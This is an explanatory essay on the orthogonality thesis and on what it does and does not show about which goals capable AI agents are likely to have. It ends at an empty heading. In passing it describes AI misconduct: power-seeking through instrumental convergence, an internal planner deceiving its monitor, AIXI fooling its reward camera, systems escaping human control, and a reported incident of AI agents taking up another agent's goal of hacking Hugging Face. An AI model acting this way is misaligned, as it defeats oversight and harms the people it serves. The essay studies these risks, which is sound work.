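# The orthogonality thesis and the likelihood of different kinds of agent

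## What the orthogonality thesis says and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. On this view, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which minds are possible, but people often cite it when discussing what the minds that engineers actually build are likely to want. Much of the dispute is about whether a claim about what is possible can support a claim about what is likely.

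### Agents, final goals and intelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes artificial agents as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model can become part of such an agent when a surrounding program takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. It can be hard to tell whether a system has goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong settles for an informal test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals.

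A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A paperclip maker may also want steel and electricity, but only as means, and the thesis does not cover wants of that sort. (Agents with very different final goals may have reason to pursue the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence.)

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not the ends are worth having. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but replies that the man could still be a superb planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The same reply applies to morality. Even if there are objective moral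 facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

### The statement and its hedges

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restates this more plainly, with two hedges, saying that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less" any final goal.

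"In principle" limits the claim to logical possibility. According to a footnote in the paper, it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system some chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the logical form explicit by saying that at least one possible agent, in the whole space of designs, has the goal in question. Particular designs may be unable to have that goal without contradicting the thesis, as long as some other design could have it. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it want large diamonds to exist in the world.

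Yudkowsky also separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent that optimises for paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason just as well. Even the strong form doesn't address how often anyone would build such an agent.

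"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. His version excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents with the remaining goals can exist.

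The thesis draws partly on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. One objection to the thesis is that enough intelligence would give an agent true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would then motivate it. If Hume was right, the beliefs alone would not be enough. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky uses another of Hume's points, the gap between what is and what ought to be. A paperclip maximiser can choose its actions by answering only factual questions, chiefly how many paperclips each action would produce.

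### Three claims under one word

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain that each agent has a pair of coordinates and any pair is possible, though they doubt that goals fit on a single line. A graph of people's heights and weights also has axes at right angles, yet the points cluster along a diagonal. The axes determine which points are possible but leave open where the points cluster. In statistics, however, "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated", which is a claim about where they cluster. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes a good deal of confusion about this to the name.

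At least three claims can pass under the word:

- Possibility: for nearly every goal G and level of intelligence I, an agent with both could exist. In symbols, for nearly all G and I, there is a possible agent a such that goal(a) = G and intelligence(a) = I.
- Statistical independence: learning how intelligent an agent is gives no information about its goal. In symbols, P(G | I) = P(G) for every G and I, where P(G | I) is the probability of the goal given the level of intelligence.
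- Even spread: no goal is much likelier than another. In symbols, P(G₁) ≈ P(G₂) for any two goals, so that with n goals each has a probability of about 1/n.

A made-up case shows how they come apart. Suppose that engineers build a hundred agents, distributed as follows.

| Final goal | Lower intelligence | Higher intelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Win at chess | 20 | 7 | 27 |
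| Count grains of sand | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Make paperclips | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Possibility holds because every goal occurs at both levels of intelligence. A missing combination of goal and intelligence would not refute it, since an agent can be possible and never be built. Independence fails because 60% of all the agents want to help people, but 80% of the more intelligent ones do. The goals are also far from evenly spread, with twelve agents that want to help people for every one that wants to make paperclips.

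Independence and an even spread also do not imply each other. If both columns read 30, 14, 4 and 2, intelligence would carry no information about goals, but most agents would still want to help people. If the lower column read 20, 20, 5 and 5 and the higher one 5, 5, 20 and 20, each goal would have 25 agents, but only 10% of the more intelligent agents would want to help people, compared with 40% of the less intelligent ones.

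Writers move between these readings, sometimes within a page. Bostrom states the thesis as a possibility and a little later mentions the "independence of intelligence and final goals" that it implies. Armstrong first describes goals and intelligence as "independent of each other", then narrows the claim to what can exist. Recent papers also vary. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) calls intelligence and goals "largely independent", while *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls them "logically independent", which is closer to possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes what an agent could do "in theory", but also takes the thesis to assume an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values. It rejects the paperclip scenario as unrealistic for that reason.

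In an informal poll reported in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment under that poll may have influenced them. Both samples are tiny. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* separates the two readings. It accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of designs, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the claim that realistic training and competition would plausibly leave such a goal in place.

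### From the thesis to danger

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They take the conclusion to be that such AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of the human species. Tarsney gives a fuller outline, which adds the difficulty of giving an agent the intended goals and the usefulness of power. Put together, and stated in a strong form, the argument runs:

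1. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
2. So a highly intelligent agent need not care about human welfare.
3. People will probably build agents far more capable than themselves.
4. Those agents will probably have final goals that leave human welfare out. *(A claim about the likelihood of goals enters here.)*
5. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including resources and power.
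6. Agents far more capable than people would probably obtain those means at people's expense.
7. So building such agents will probably end in catastrophe.

Line 4 is the first step in the argument that depends on which goals are likely, although other lines contain the word "probably". Lines 1 and 2 would be true even if every highly intelligent agent ever built turned out to be kind.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) reconstructs the argument and writes that it is "[possible/highly probable]" that the powerful systems people create will be indifferent to humans. Goertzel accepts "possible" but complains that advocates of the argument kept asserting "highly probable".

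The orthogonality thesis doesn't by itself establish which desires an AI is likely to have. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, reports the usual inference that orthogonality "suggests" a superintelligent AI is unlikely to have desires like ours. Gallow notes an obvious worry that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want, but then grants, for the sake of argument, that the AI's desires are a random sample from all possible ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes beyond what is true in principle and says that "in practice" current methods can produce an enormously wide variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. That claim would need evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals.

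If line 4 includes "possibly", a more modest argument remains. Tarsney combines the thesis with the difficulty of checking an agent's values before release, and concludes that if most goals favour seeking power, nobody should be extremely confident in advance that a new agent will not seek it. Armstrong sees the thesis as useful in practice mainly for warning designers that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

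Müller and Cannon also object to how the argument uses the word "intelligence". They argue that an agent that outperforms people in every field would have general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They consider the thesis plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means. If they are right, lines 1 and 3 use "intelligence" in different senses, and the argument is invalid regardless of line 4.

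### Why the argument requires a measure

Saying that one kind of agent is more likely than another requires a way to weigh sets of possible agents. A measure over agents gives each set a non-negative weight, and the combined weight of two sets with no members in common is the sum of their separate weights. If the total weight of all possible agents is one, the measure is a probability distribution. Let S be the set of highly intelligent agents, H the set of agents that care about human welfare, and μ the measure. Line 4 is then the claim that μ(S and H) / μ(S) is small. The thesis guarantees that some members of S are outside H, which is compatible with any value of this fraction.

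We can't compare how likely two kinds of agent are by counting them, because there may be infinitely many of each. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. The same problem arises with whole numbers. In the usual order, one in ten is a multiple of ten, but if we list them so that multiples of ten alternate with other numbers, the share appears to be a half.

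Even when the possibilities are finite in number, their probabilities depend on how they are weighted. Yudkowsky imagines a space of minds that each take a million bits to describe, which gives 2^1,000,000 minds, and uses this number to argue that "some mind has this property" has a vast number of chances to be true. To find how probable the property is, one would also have to decide how much weight to give each mind. In the table above, 80% of the more intelligent agents want to help people when the weights follow the number of agents built. If the four goals are weighted equally instead, the figure drops to 25%, although the same agents are possible.

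The weights also have to fit the population in question. Goertzel objects that people will design and teach the agents they build, so these agents will be nothing like random draws from the space of possible minds. Line 5 raises the same difficulty with the phrase "a wide range of final goals", which Bostrom uses to state instrumental convergence. Goertzel asks whether the phrase means 90% of goals or 1%. Tarsney makes it precise with a probability distribution meant to express ignorance of an agent's goals. The distribution covers every way of assigning the agent a degree of desire for each outcome, and it treats any assignment as just as likely as one with the same degrees shuffled among the outcomes.

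## How existence proofs work and what they establish

An existence proof shows that at least one thing of some kind is possible. The easiest way to give one is to produce an example. Armstrong lists scientists of very different character, from Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs. Kaczynski alone refutes the claim that gifted scientists are always good people. No superintelligent machine existed in 2012, when Armstrong drafted his argument for the orthogonality thesis, so he relied on constructions. A construction explains how to combine parts that are possible, or that opponents accept as possible, into the agent in question. Any doubt about the parts therefore applies to the conclusion too.

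Armstrong's argument has three stages, on ideal agents, human-level AIs and superintelligent AIs. In the first stage, "can exist" means that an agent could exist in theory. In the other two, it means that people could build the agent, provided they could build an AI of that level at all. Armstrong doesn't claim that an agent could change goals freely as it became more intelligent. Because anyone can make a capable agent less capable, he needs examples only of highly capable agents.

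### Ideal agents with any goal plugged in

A utility function gives every outcome a number. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. It needs beliefs about what its actions would lead to, a way to search through possible actions, and a utility function. A designer can replace the utility function without changing the other two.

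AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the best-known ideal agent of roughly this type. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses the mixture to predict what would follow each action. It then adopts the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σₜ γₜ E[rₜ | π],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E[rₜ | π] is the reward the agent expects at that step if it follows π, and γₜ is a discount that keeps the sum finite. No computer could run AIXI. Computable relatives such as AIXItl exist on paper, but they need impractical amounts of computing power.

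An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) helps show what replacing an agent's goal does. An agent repeatedly chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 carries a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. If the first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. Now suppose a designer keeps the agent's beliefs but gives it a new utility function, worth 1 if the first reward is 2 and 0 otherwise. Choosing 1 first is now worth 0 and choosing 2 first is worth 1/2, so the agent chooses 2, even though its beliefs are the same as before.

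Armstrong's 2012 draft claimed that AIXI would work with any utility function. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this was false because AIXI maximises a reward that reaches it through its senses. Suppose an engineer connects the reward to a camera that counts paperclips. AIXI will make paperclips if that is the best way to raise the count, but holding a photograph of paperclips up to the camera might do just as well. The engineer can't write "paperclips" into the utility function either, because the programs in AIXI's mixture may describe the world in very different terms, with no fixed place to look for a paperclip. Armstrong accepted the correction. In the published version, he instead pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal and, in a footnote, sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal.

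Much of the first stage still holds. Ideal agents with different reward signals still reason equally well and behave very differently, which is already a problem for anyone who thinks that perfect reasoning leads to a single goal. Wyeth and Hutter have also extended AIXI to any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and proved that an optimal policy exists. A utility function is continuous in this sense if two histories have nearly the same utility when they agree for long enough.

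Without a condition of this kind, there may be no best policy. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which an agent presses button a or b at every step. Pressing b for the first time at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more step to press b always improves the result, so an agent that keeps looking for the best moment waits forever and gets nothing. It could still get close to 1 by pressing b at some late step.

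Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions cover only what the agent does and observes, so the photograph remains a problem. The LessWrong post suggests a utility function defined over the agent's actions and the programs that might be running the world. An agent with this function could care about events it never sees. However, somebody would have to write a function that recognises paperclips inside any program, which is close to the difficulty Yudkowsky raised.

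Armstrong has another ideal agent that avoids this difficulty. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, predicts future events, and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. Because the supercomputer predicts the events themselves, its advice can be about paperclips, not just about what a camera would record. Like AIXI, it couldn't exist in our world. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a related obstacle to building a version of AIXI. AIXI reasons as if it were separate from its environment and exchanged only observations and actions with it, but a physical machine would be part of the world it was trying to predict.

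Armstrong uses a thought experiment to get from ideal agents to physically possible ones. An agent with unlimited resources and some goal G tries to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G there. If it succeeds, the AI is a highly intelligent agent with goal G that our universe could contain. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, since the conclusion is only about the AI it designs. Similarly, a mathematician can show that a number exists by describing a search that no computer could complete.

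The weak point is the assumption that an unlimited designer could build a capable agent for any goal G. Such a designer would presumably find the best physically possible agent for pursuing G, but if wanting G interfered with planning, even that agent would be a mediocre planner. Armstrong replies by listing what a critic would have to accept. For some goal G, a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources would have to fail to build an efficient agent that pursued it, and so would every alien society. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. These claims sound extraordinary, but Armstrong admits that they all follow from the single claim that no such agent is possible. A commenter on the draft made the same point, arguing that if most goals contained a hidden inconsistency, all the failures would follow at once. The list shows how much the critic's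 position implies, but its items aren't separate pieces of evidence against that position.

### Human-level AIs that people could build

An agent might be physically possible but beyond anyone's ability to build. Armstrong's second stage therefore assumes that people can build human-level AIs, and asks which goals those AIs could have. If the design includes a separate utility function written by the programmers, the question is easy to answer, because they can change the AI's goals by writing a different function. Neural networks and human brains have no such component, so Armstrong looks for arguments that don't depend on one.

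Armstrong's main argument uses people as examples. If somebody has had a certain goal, a human-level mind can have it, and a sufficiently detailed digital copy of that person's brain would be a human-level AI with the same goal. Armstrong thinks the conclusion is also reasonable for AIs that aren't copies, since people understand human goals best and will probably model their designs on human minds. The range of human goals is wide, as people have included saints and serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and spectators who enjoyed watching public torture.

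A commenter objected that some of these aren't final goals, because some serial killers hate their compulsion and would be glad to lose it. Armstrong answered that he was giving an existence argument, which needs only one serial killer who wholeheartedly wants to kill. He is right, and the argument would work equally well whether there had been one such person in history or a hundred million.

As far as anyone knows, no human has had filling the universe with paperclips as their highest goal. To show that an AI could pursue such a goal, Armstrong starts from the fact that people do a far wider range of things as means than as ends. Many people would do almost anything at gunpoint, and the threat would not make them less intelligent. He proposes building both the person threatened and the person making the threat into one AI. One part is a human-level planner that values its own survival above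 everything else, and the other is a simple monitor that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes or erases the planner if progress stops. A gentler version could be modelled on an employee and a company, with wages as an internal reward.

Armstrong informally treats the combined system as having goal G if it brings about G from many different starting points. But the planner inside wants only to survive. It would have reason to deceive the monitor if that were easier than making paperclips, just as AIXI would have reason to fool the camera. The construction therefore works best for goals that a monitor can check reliably. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike planner would come to adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages adopt their captors' aims, and the monitor would then be unnecessary. This psychological claim might not hold for a planner that was unlike a person.

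He has several other ways of widening the range:

- Change some of an agent's code at random, then restore whatever intelligence it lost.
- Build an agent whose only aim is to frustrate the plans of another agent.
- Combine agents with different goals and let them bargain over a joint one.
- Edit the mind of a devoted charity worker so that "saving lives" becomes "maximising paperclips" (Armstrong calls this more speculative).

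He concludes that people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that human beings can understand.

Armstrong changed the wording of his conclusion between versions. His draft says that if people can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with more or less any final goal. His 2013 paper says only that there is "extremely little constraint" on the goals of such AIs, and that his results make the thesis more likely for agents people could build but don't prove it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the paper for leaving unclear whether it claims theoretical possibility or something stronger. The phrase about constraint could indeed mean either that high intelligence rules out very few goals or that learning an agent's intelligence should barely change anyone's estimate of its goals. The constructions support only the first reading. For example, the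 fact that a serial killer's brain can be copied doesn't show how often anyone would copy one.

### Superintelligences that people could build

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable in its third stage. People would have to create a superintelligence by some process, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, and that process might be unable to reach some goals. He describes two ways the thesis could fail. Under "incompleteness", no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. Under "convergence", every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the set human beings already have.

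Armstrong's argument against convergence uses the earlier stages. According to the first stage, a superintelligence with any given goal G is possible, and according to the second, so is a human-level AI that wants G. If this AI can build a superintelligence, it has a strong reason to make its creation want G too, because otherwise less of G will come about. If it suspects that highly intelligent minds tend to abandon G, it will try to prevent that. Convergence requires such attempts to fail for the vast majority of goals, which Armstrong finds very unlikely. He admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since a superintelligence might be unable to have a few kinds of goal for reasons particular to those goals.

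The argument assumes that a builder who knows about a danger to its goal has a good chance of avoiding it. People often know about a problem for years without being able to solve it. A commenter on the draft also described a weaker opposing view, on which a superintelligence could have goal G, but the slightest drift in its values would carry it away from G and towards one right goal. A determined builder might then still make a paperclip maximiser, while nobody would make one by accident. Armstrong replied that he would see whether he could work the issue of drift into the argument. (Another commenter suggested that the philosophical ability needed for self-improvement might also lead every agent to the same goal.)

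The other main argument of this stage concerns an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Armstrong imagines connecting it to a human-level AI with goal G, which thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and chooses the one that best achieves G. He counts the pair as a single superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible would have to say that people can't build Oracles. He finds that hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. A critic would have to explain why people could make this skill available to agents with some goals but not others.

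However, the pair may be less impressive than the Oracle alone. A plan with only 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2^100 versions, about 10^30, so the human-level AI can't ask about them all. If it asks only about plans that it thinks of itself, it can use the Oracle to reject bad ones but not to find brilliant ones. It could ask the Oracle for the plan that would produce the most G, but then the Oracle has to search for plans as well as predict their results. The human-level AI would also have to understand the answers well enough to recognise G in them. The argument also assumes that people can build an Oracle. If the only workable way to create a superintelligence were, say, to let copies of human minds improve themselves, a general-purpose Oracle might be available only to people who already had a superintelligence.

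### Why wanting paperclips need not get in the way

The thought experiment about the unlimited designer left open whether a goal could itself be a handicap. Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't have to be, using the example of aliens who pay people for paperclips. These people would work out how to make paperclips, but they would also grow food and do scientific research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same factual questions, and would have the same reasons to recharge and learn physics.

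*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) cites a shorter version of the recipe that Yudkowsky gave in 2013: work out how many paperclips each action leads to, then connect the answer to whatever controls the machine's actions. Marks adds that being able to build something is no reason to expect it. A species that worked towards its own extinction is possible, but natural selection would be unlikely to produce one.

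Yudkowsky's general claim is that agents are as tractable as their goals, meaning that pursuing a goal is no harder for an agent that wants it than for one that is paid to pursue it. Some goals are hopeless for any agent. For example, nobody would know how to begin making a scrambled code, computed from the exact quantum state of the universe, come out as zero as often as possible, even if they were offered payment. Such goals are compatible with the thesis, because Yudkowsky claims only that wanting them adds no further difficulty.

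According to the strong version of the thesis, a paperclip maximiser need not be twisted or inefficient, but this could be false. Suppose an agent could want paperclips only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they were, and this blind spot also made it worse at science. A mind that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot, so it could become more intelligent than one that wanted them. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute the strong version. If it were especially hard for an agent to keep pursuing paperclips, or to build successors that did, he would also count that against the thesis rather than define the thesis to exclude such problems.

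Some of the evidence for the strong version comes from mathematical descriptions of agents. By early 2017, researchers had described agents that could reason about their own design and keep their original utility function. These agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered, so they were far from practical. Yudkowsky argues that critics must explain why researchers could make such designs efficient for an agent that values all sapient life but not for one that values paperclips. That is a fair demand, but the lack of a known reason for a difference is weaker support than an efficient design would be.

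Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed this point in the discussion under Yudkowsky's article. Yudkowsky was 99% confident in the thesis, and his proposed test was whether a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% was far too high even if the standard were 50% efficiency. The only robust argument he saw was about agents with unlimited computing power, and it had no bearing on efficiency. He suggested that a system might have to represent its goal in many places to steer its own internal activity, so complicated goals would use more resources than simple ones. He also thought that an agent with human values was more likely to be at a disadvantage than a paperclip maximiser, in which case most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news.

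The disadvantage might be small. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two either way. A project that is 5% less productive still wins about 48% of the time. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic about designs that separate goals cleanly from intelligence. It describes full generality as requiring too many resources to be practical, and full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and specialisation. If that is right, agents with odd goals remain possible, but the most efficient way to build a capable system may be to let its abilities and goals develop together.

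### Goals that the thesis leaves out

Some exceptions to the thesis are stranger than the desire to be stupid. Armstrong mentions an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is a true sentence that a given formal system can't prove, so if the agent became that version, it couldn't prove the statement. Other goals refer to intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. It is hard to see how an agent with such a goal would have become intelligent.

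Goals too complex to use are less of a problem if the agent can refer to them indirectly. Christiano's example is an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. The agent can store a short pointer instead of a long description. But somebody would still have to fit the description into the envelope, and the agent would have to consult it.

Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think, because the thesis is meant to cover goals about outcomes. "Make paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips" describes a motive as well as an outcome, so an agent that simply values paperclips can't satisfy it. An agent can still try to achieve a contradictory outcome, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even though it can't succeed. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic.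 It would realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which some mathematicians have attempted.

A mathematical objection applies to far more goals than these. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as programs. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the set of possible minds is countable, meaning that a numbered list could include all of them. The list would be infinite, because someone could always copy a mind and change its favourite number from N to N + 1. But if a goal is a ranking of possible states of the world, and there are infinitely many states, no numbered list can include every goal.

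To see why, divide the states into numbered pairs and consider only which member of each pair a ranking puts higher. Suppose a numbered list contained every ranking. We could then construct a new ranking that disagrees with the first ranking on the list about the first pair, with the second ranking about the second pair, and so on. The new ranking would not be on the list, so no list can be complete, which means there are uncountably many rankings. Since there are only countably many programs, almost all rankings are goals that no program could have.

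The person who raised this objection, in a comment on Armstrong's draft, proposed a more modest thesis called "upscalability". Under this thesis, if an agent with goal G is possible, then a much more intelligent agent with goal G is possible too. Armstrong's restriction to goals of feasible complexity also excludes rankings with no finite description. Either change answers the objection, but "more or less any goal" then has to mean something like "nearly any goal that somebody could state", such as one about paperclips, human welfare or grains of sand, rather than "most of the mathematically possible rankings".

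Circular preferences are another exception. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, asks whether arbitrarily powerful agents could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis told Geraschenko that such preferences don't count as goals. But if people exclude them because they conflict with current knowledge of intelligence, later discoveries might justify excluding more. And if a "goal" is whatever a powerful agent can want, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments he cares about would still work if every agent had consistent preferences, since both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would still be possible. This answers the example, but not Geraschenko's suspicion that undiscovered theorems may restrict the goals of very powerful agents.

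### What a single example refutes

"Every intelligent agent will be moral" has the form "for every x, if x is intelligent, then x is moral," so one intelligent agent that isn't moral makes it false. How much the example refutes depends on which kind of agent it is, because the general claim may be about ideal agents, physically possible agents or only those that people could build.

| Example of an intelligent agent without moral goals | What it refutes | What it leaves open |
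|---|---|---|
| An ideal agent with unlimited computing power | Perfect reasoning always produces moral goals | Whether every intelligent agent that physics allows would be moral |
| A physically possible agent that nobody could build | Every intelligent agent that physics allows would be moral | Whether every intelligent agent that people could build would be moral |
| An agent that people could build | Every intelligent agent that people could build would be moral | Whether nearly all the agents people do build will be moral |

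Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds also counts against claims that all of them share some property. On Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, the article *Mind design space is wide* supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion binary choices. A claim about every design then has at least 2^1,000,000,000 chances to be false, a number with about 301 million digits. This is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks of AI as a single group with shared traits. Yampolskiy similarly describes the roughly 100 billion human minds that have ever existed as a tiny and very uniform part of the space of possible minds.

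But the number of chances doesn't tell us how many designs are exceptions. Let each of the billion choices have the answer yes or no, and consider four claims about all designs:

- Every design has at least one yes. This fails for a single design, the one with no yes at all.
- Every design has yes as its first answer. This fails for exactly half the designs.
- Every design has yes as every answer. This fails for all designs but one.
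- In every design, the yeses and noes add up to a billion. This never fails.

Each claim covers 2^1,000,000,000 designs, and a single exception would make it false. Three of the claims are false, but the share of exceptions ranges from almost none to almost all. The remaining claim is true because arithmetic guarantees it. A large number of designs doesn't guarantee an exception, because the cases need not be independent and a single mathematical reason can settle all of them at once. Geraschenko compares the argument to saying that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. No whole number does, even though there are infinitely many of them.

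Yudkowsky agrees that the size of the space would prove too much if it were the whole argument. It would also imply, for example, that minds could have circular preferences, or could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without losing any ability. He uses it to weaken the assumption that all AIs must be alike, and relies on the tractability argument and designs of actual agents for the rest of his case. Arbital's article also notes that people can still ask what most minds are like, but the answer depends on how they weight the designs. Even the fractions in the list above, such as one half, assume equal weights.

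### When possibility is enough

In practice, we sometimes don't need to know how common a kind of agent is, for example when somebody may build it deliberately. There are far more useless arrangements of metal than working locks, but locks aren't rare, because locksmiths don't choose arrangements at random. If a dangerous agent is possible and someone has the means and desire to build it, the number of other possible agents doesn't reduce the danger.

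An agent that needs infinite computing power is no use to a saboteur, so the relevant kind of possibility is the kind in Armstrong's second and third stages. Giving a goal to a capable system that already exists may be easier still. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. Existence proofs cannot establish whether many people will want to build dangerous agents, because that depends on developers' choices.

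Possibility also matters when a guarantee has to cover every case. Suppose a company argues that its next system needs no safety testing because anything so intelligent will work out what is right and do it. This reasoning is invalid if even one equally intelligent system could be indifferent to morality. The company's system may still be safe, but its intelligence alone can't be the reason to expect that.

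If the company promises only that systems trained by its own method will be moral, a counterexample must be a system trained by that method. A paperclip maximiser built in some other way doesn't refute the promise.

The remaining case is when there are many chances for something unlikely to happen. Let p be the probability that any one new agent is dangerous, and let n be the number of agents. If the agents are independent draws, the probability that none is dangerous is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one is dangerous is

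1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 1,000 agents poses an independent risk of one in a thousand, the overall risk is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 100 agents it would be about 10%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, which is often false of software. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and so largely the same faults. If they are either all dangerous or all safe, there is only one draw, and the risk is 0.1%. If there are ten separately developed models with a hundred copies of each, the risk is about 1%. The hundreds of agents at Hugging Face received the goal of hacking the site from a common source, rather than each arriving at it by a separate accident.

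Counting running agents is therefore not enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade, improvements in hardware, spending and algorithms would together multiply effective computing power by about ten billion. People could then run about ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of human beings. If each instance were a separate draw, n would be enormous, but if nearly all of them were copies of a few models, they might add very little to it.

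Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the usual way of building agents never produces a dangerous one, and a 10% chance that it produces one in every hundred. The average risk for each agent is again 0.001. But after 1,000 agents, the probability of at least one dangerous agent is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the method never produces one. For someone who doesn't know which case is true, the draws are no longer independent, since each safe agent is slight evidence that the others will be safe too.

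The formula also needs a value for p, which an existence proof can't supply. If p is one in a million, a thousand agents carry a combined risk of only about 0.1%. The thesis doesn't imply that p is above zero. A dart can land on any point of a board, but if its position varies continuously, the probability of hitting a point chosen in advance is zero. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser may be possible even if no training method in use could produce one.

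## Whether ignorance makes all goals equally likely

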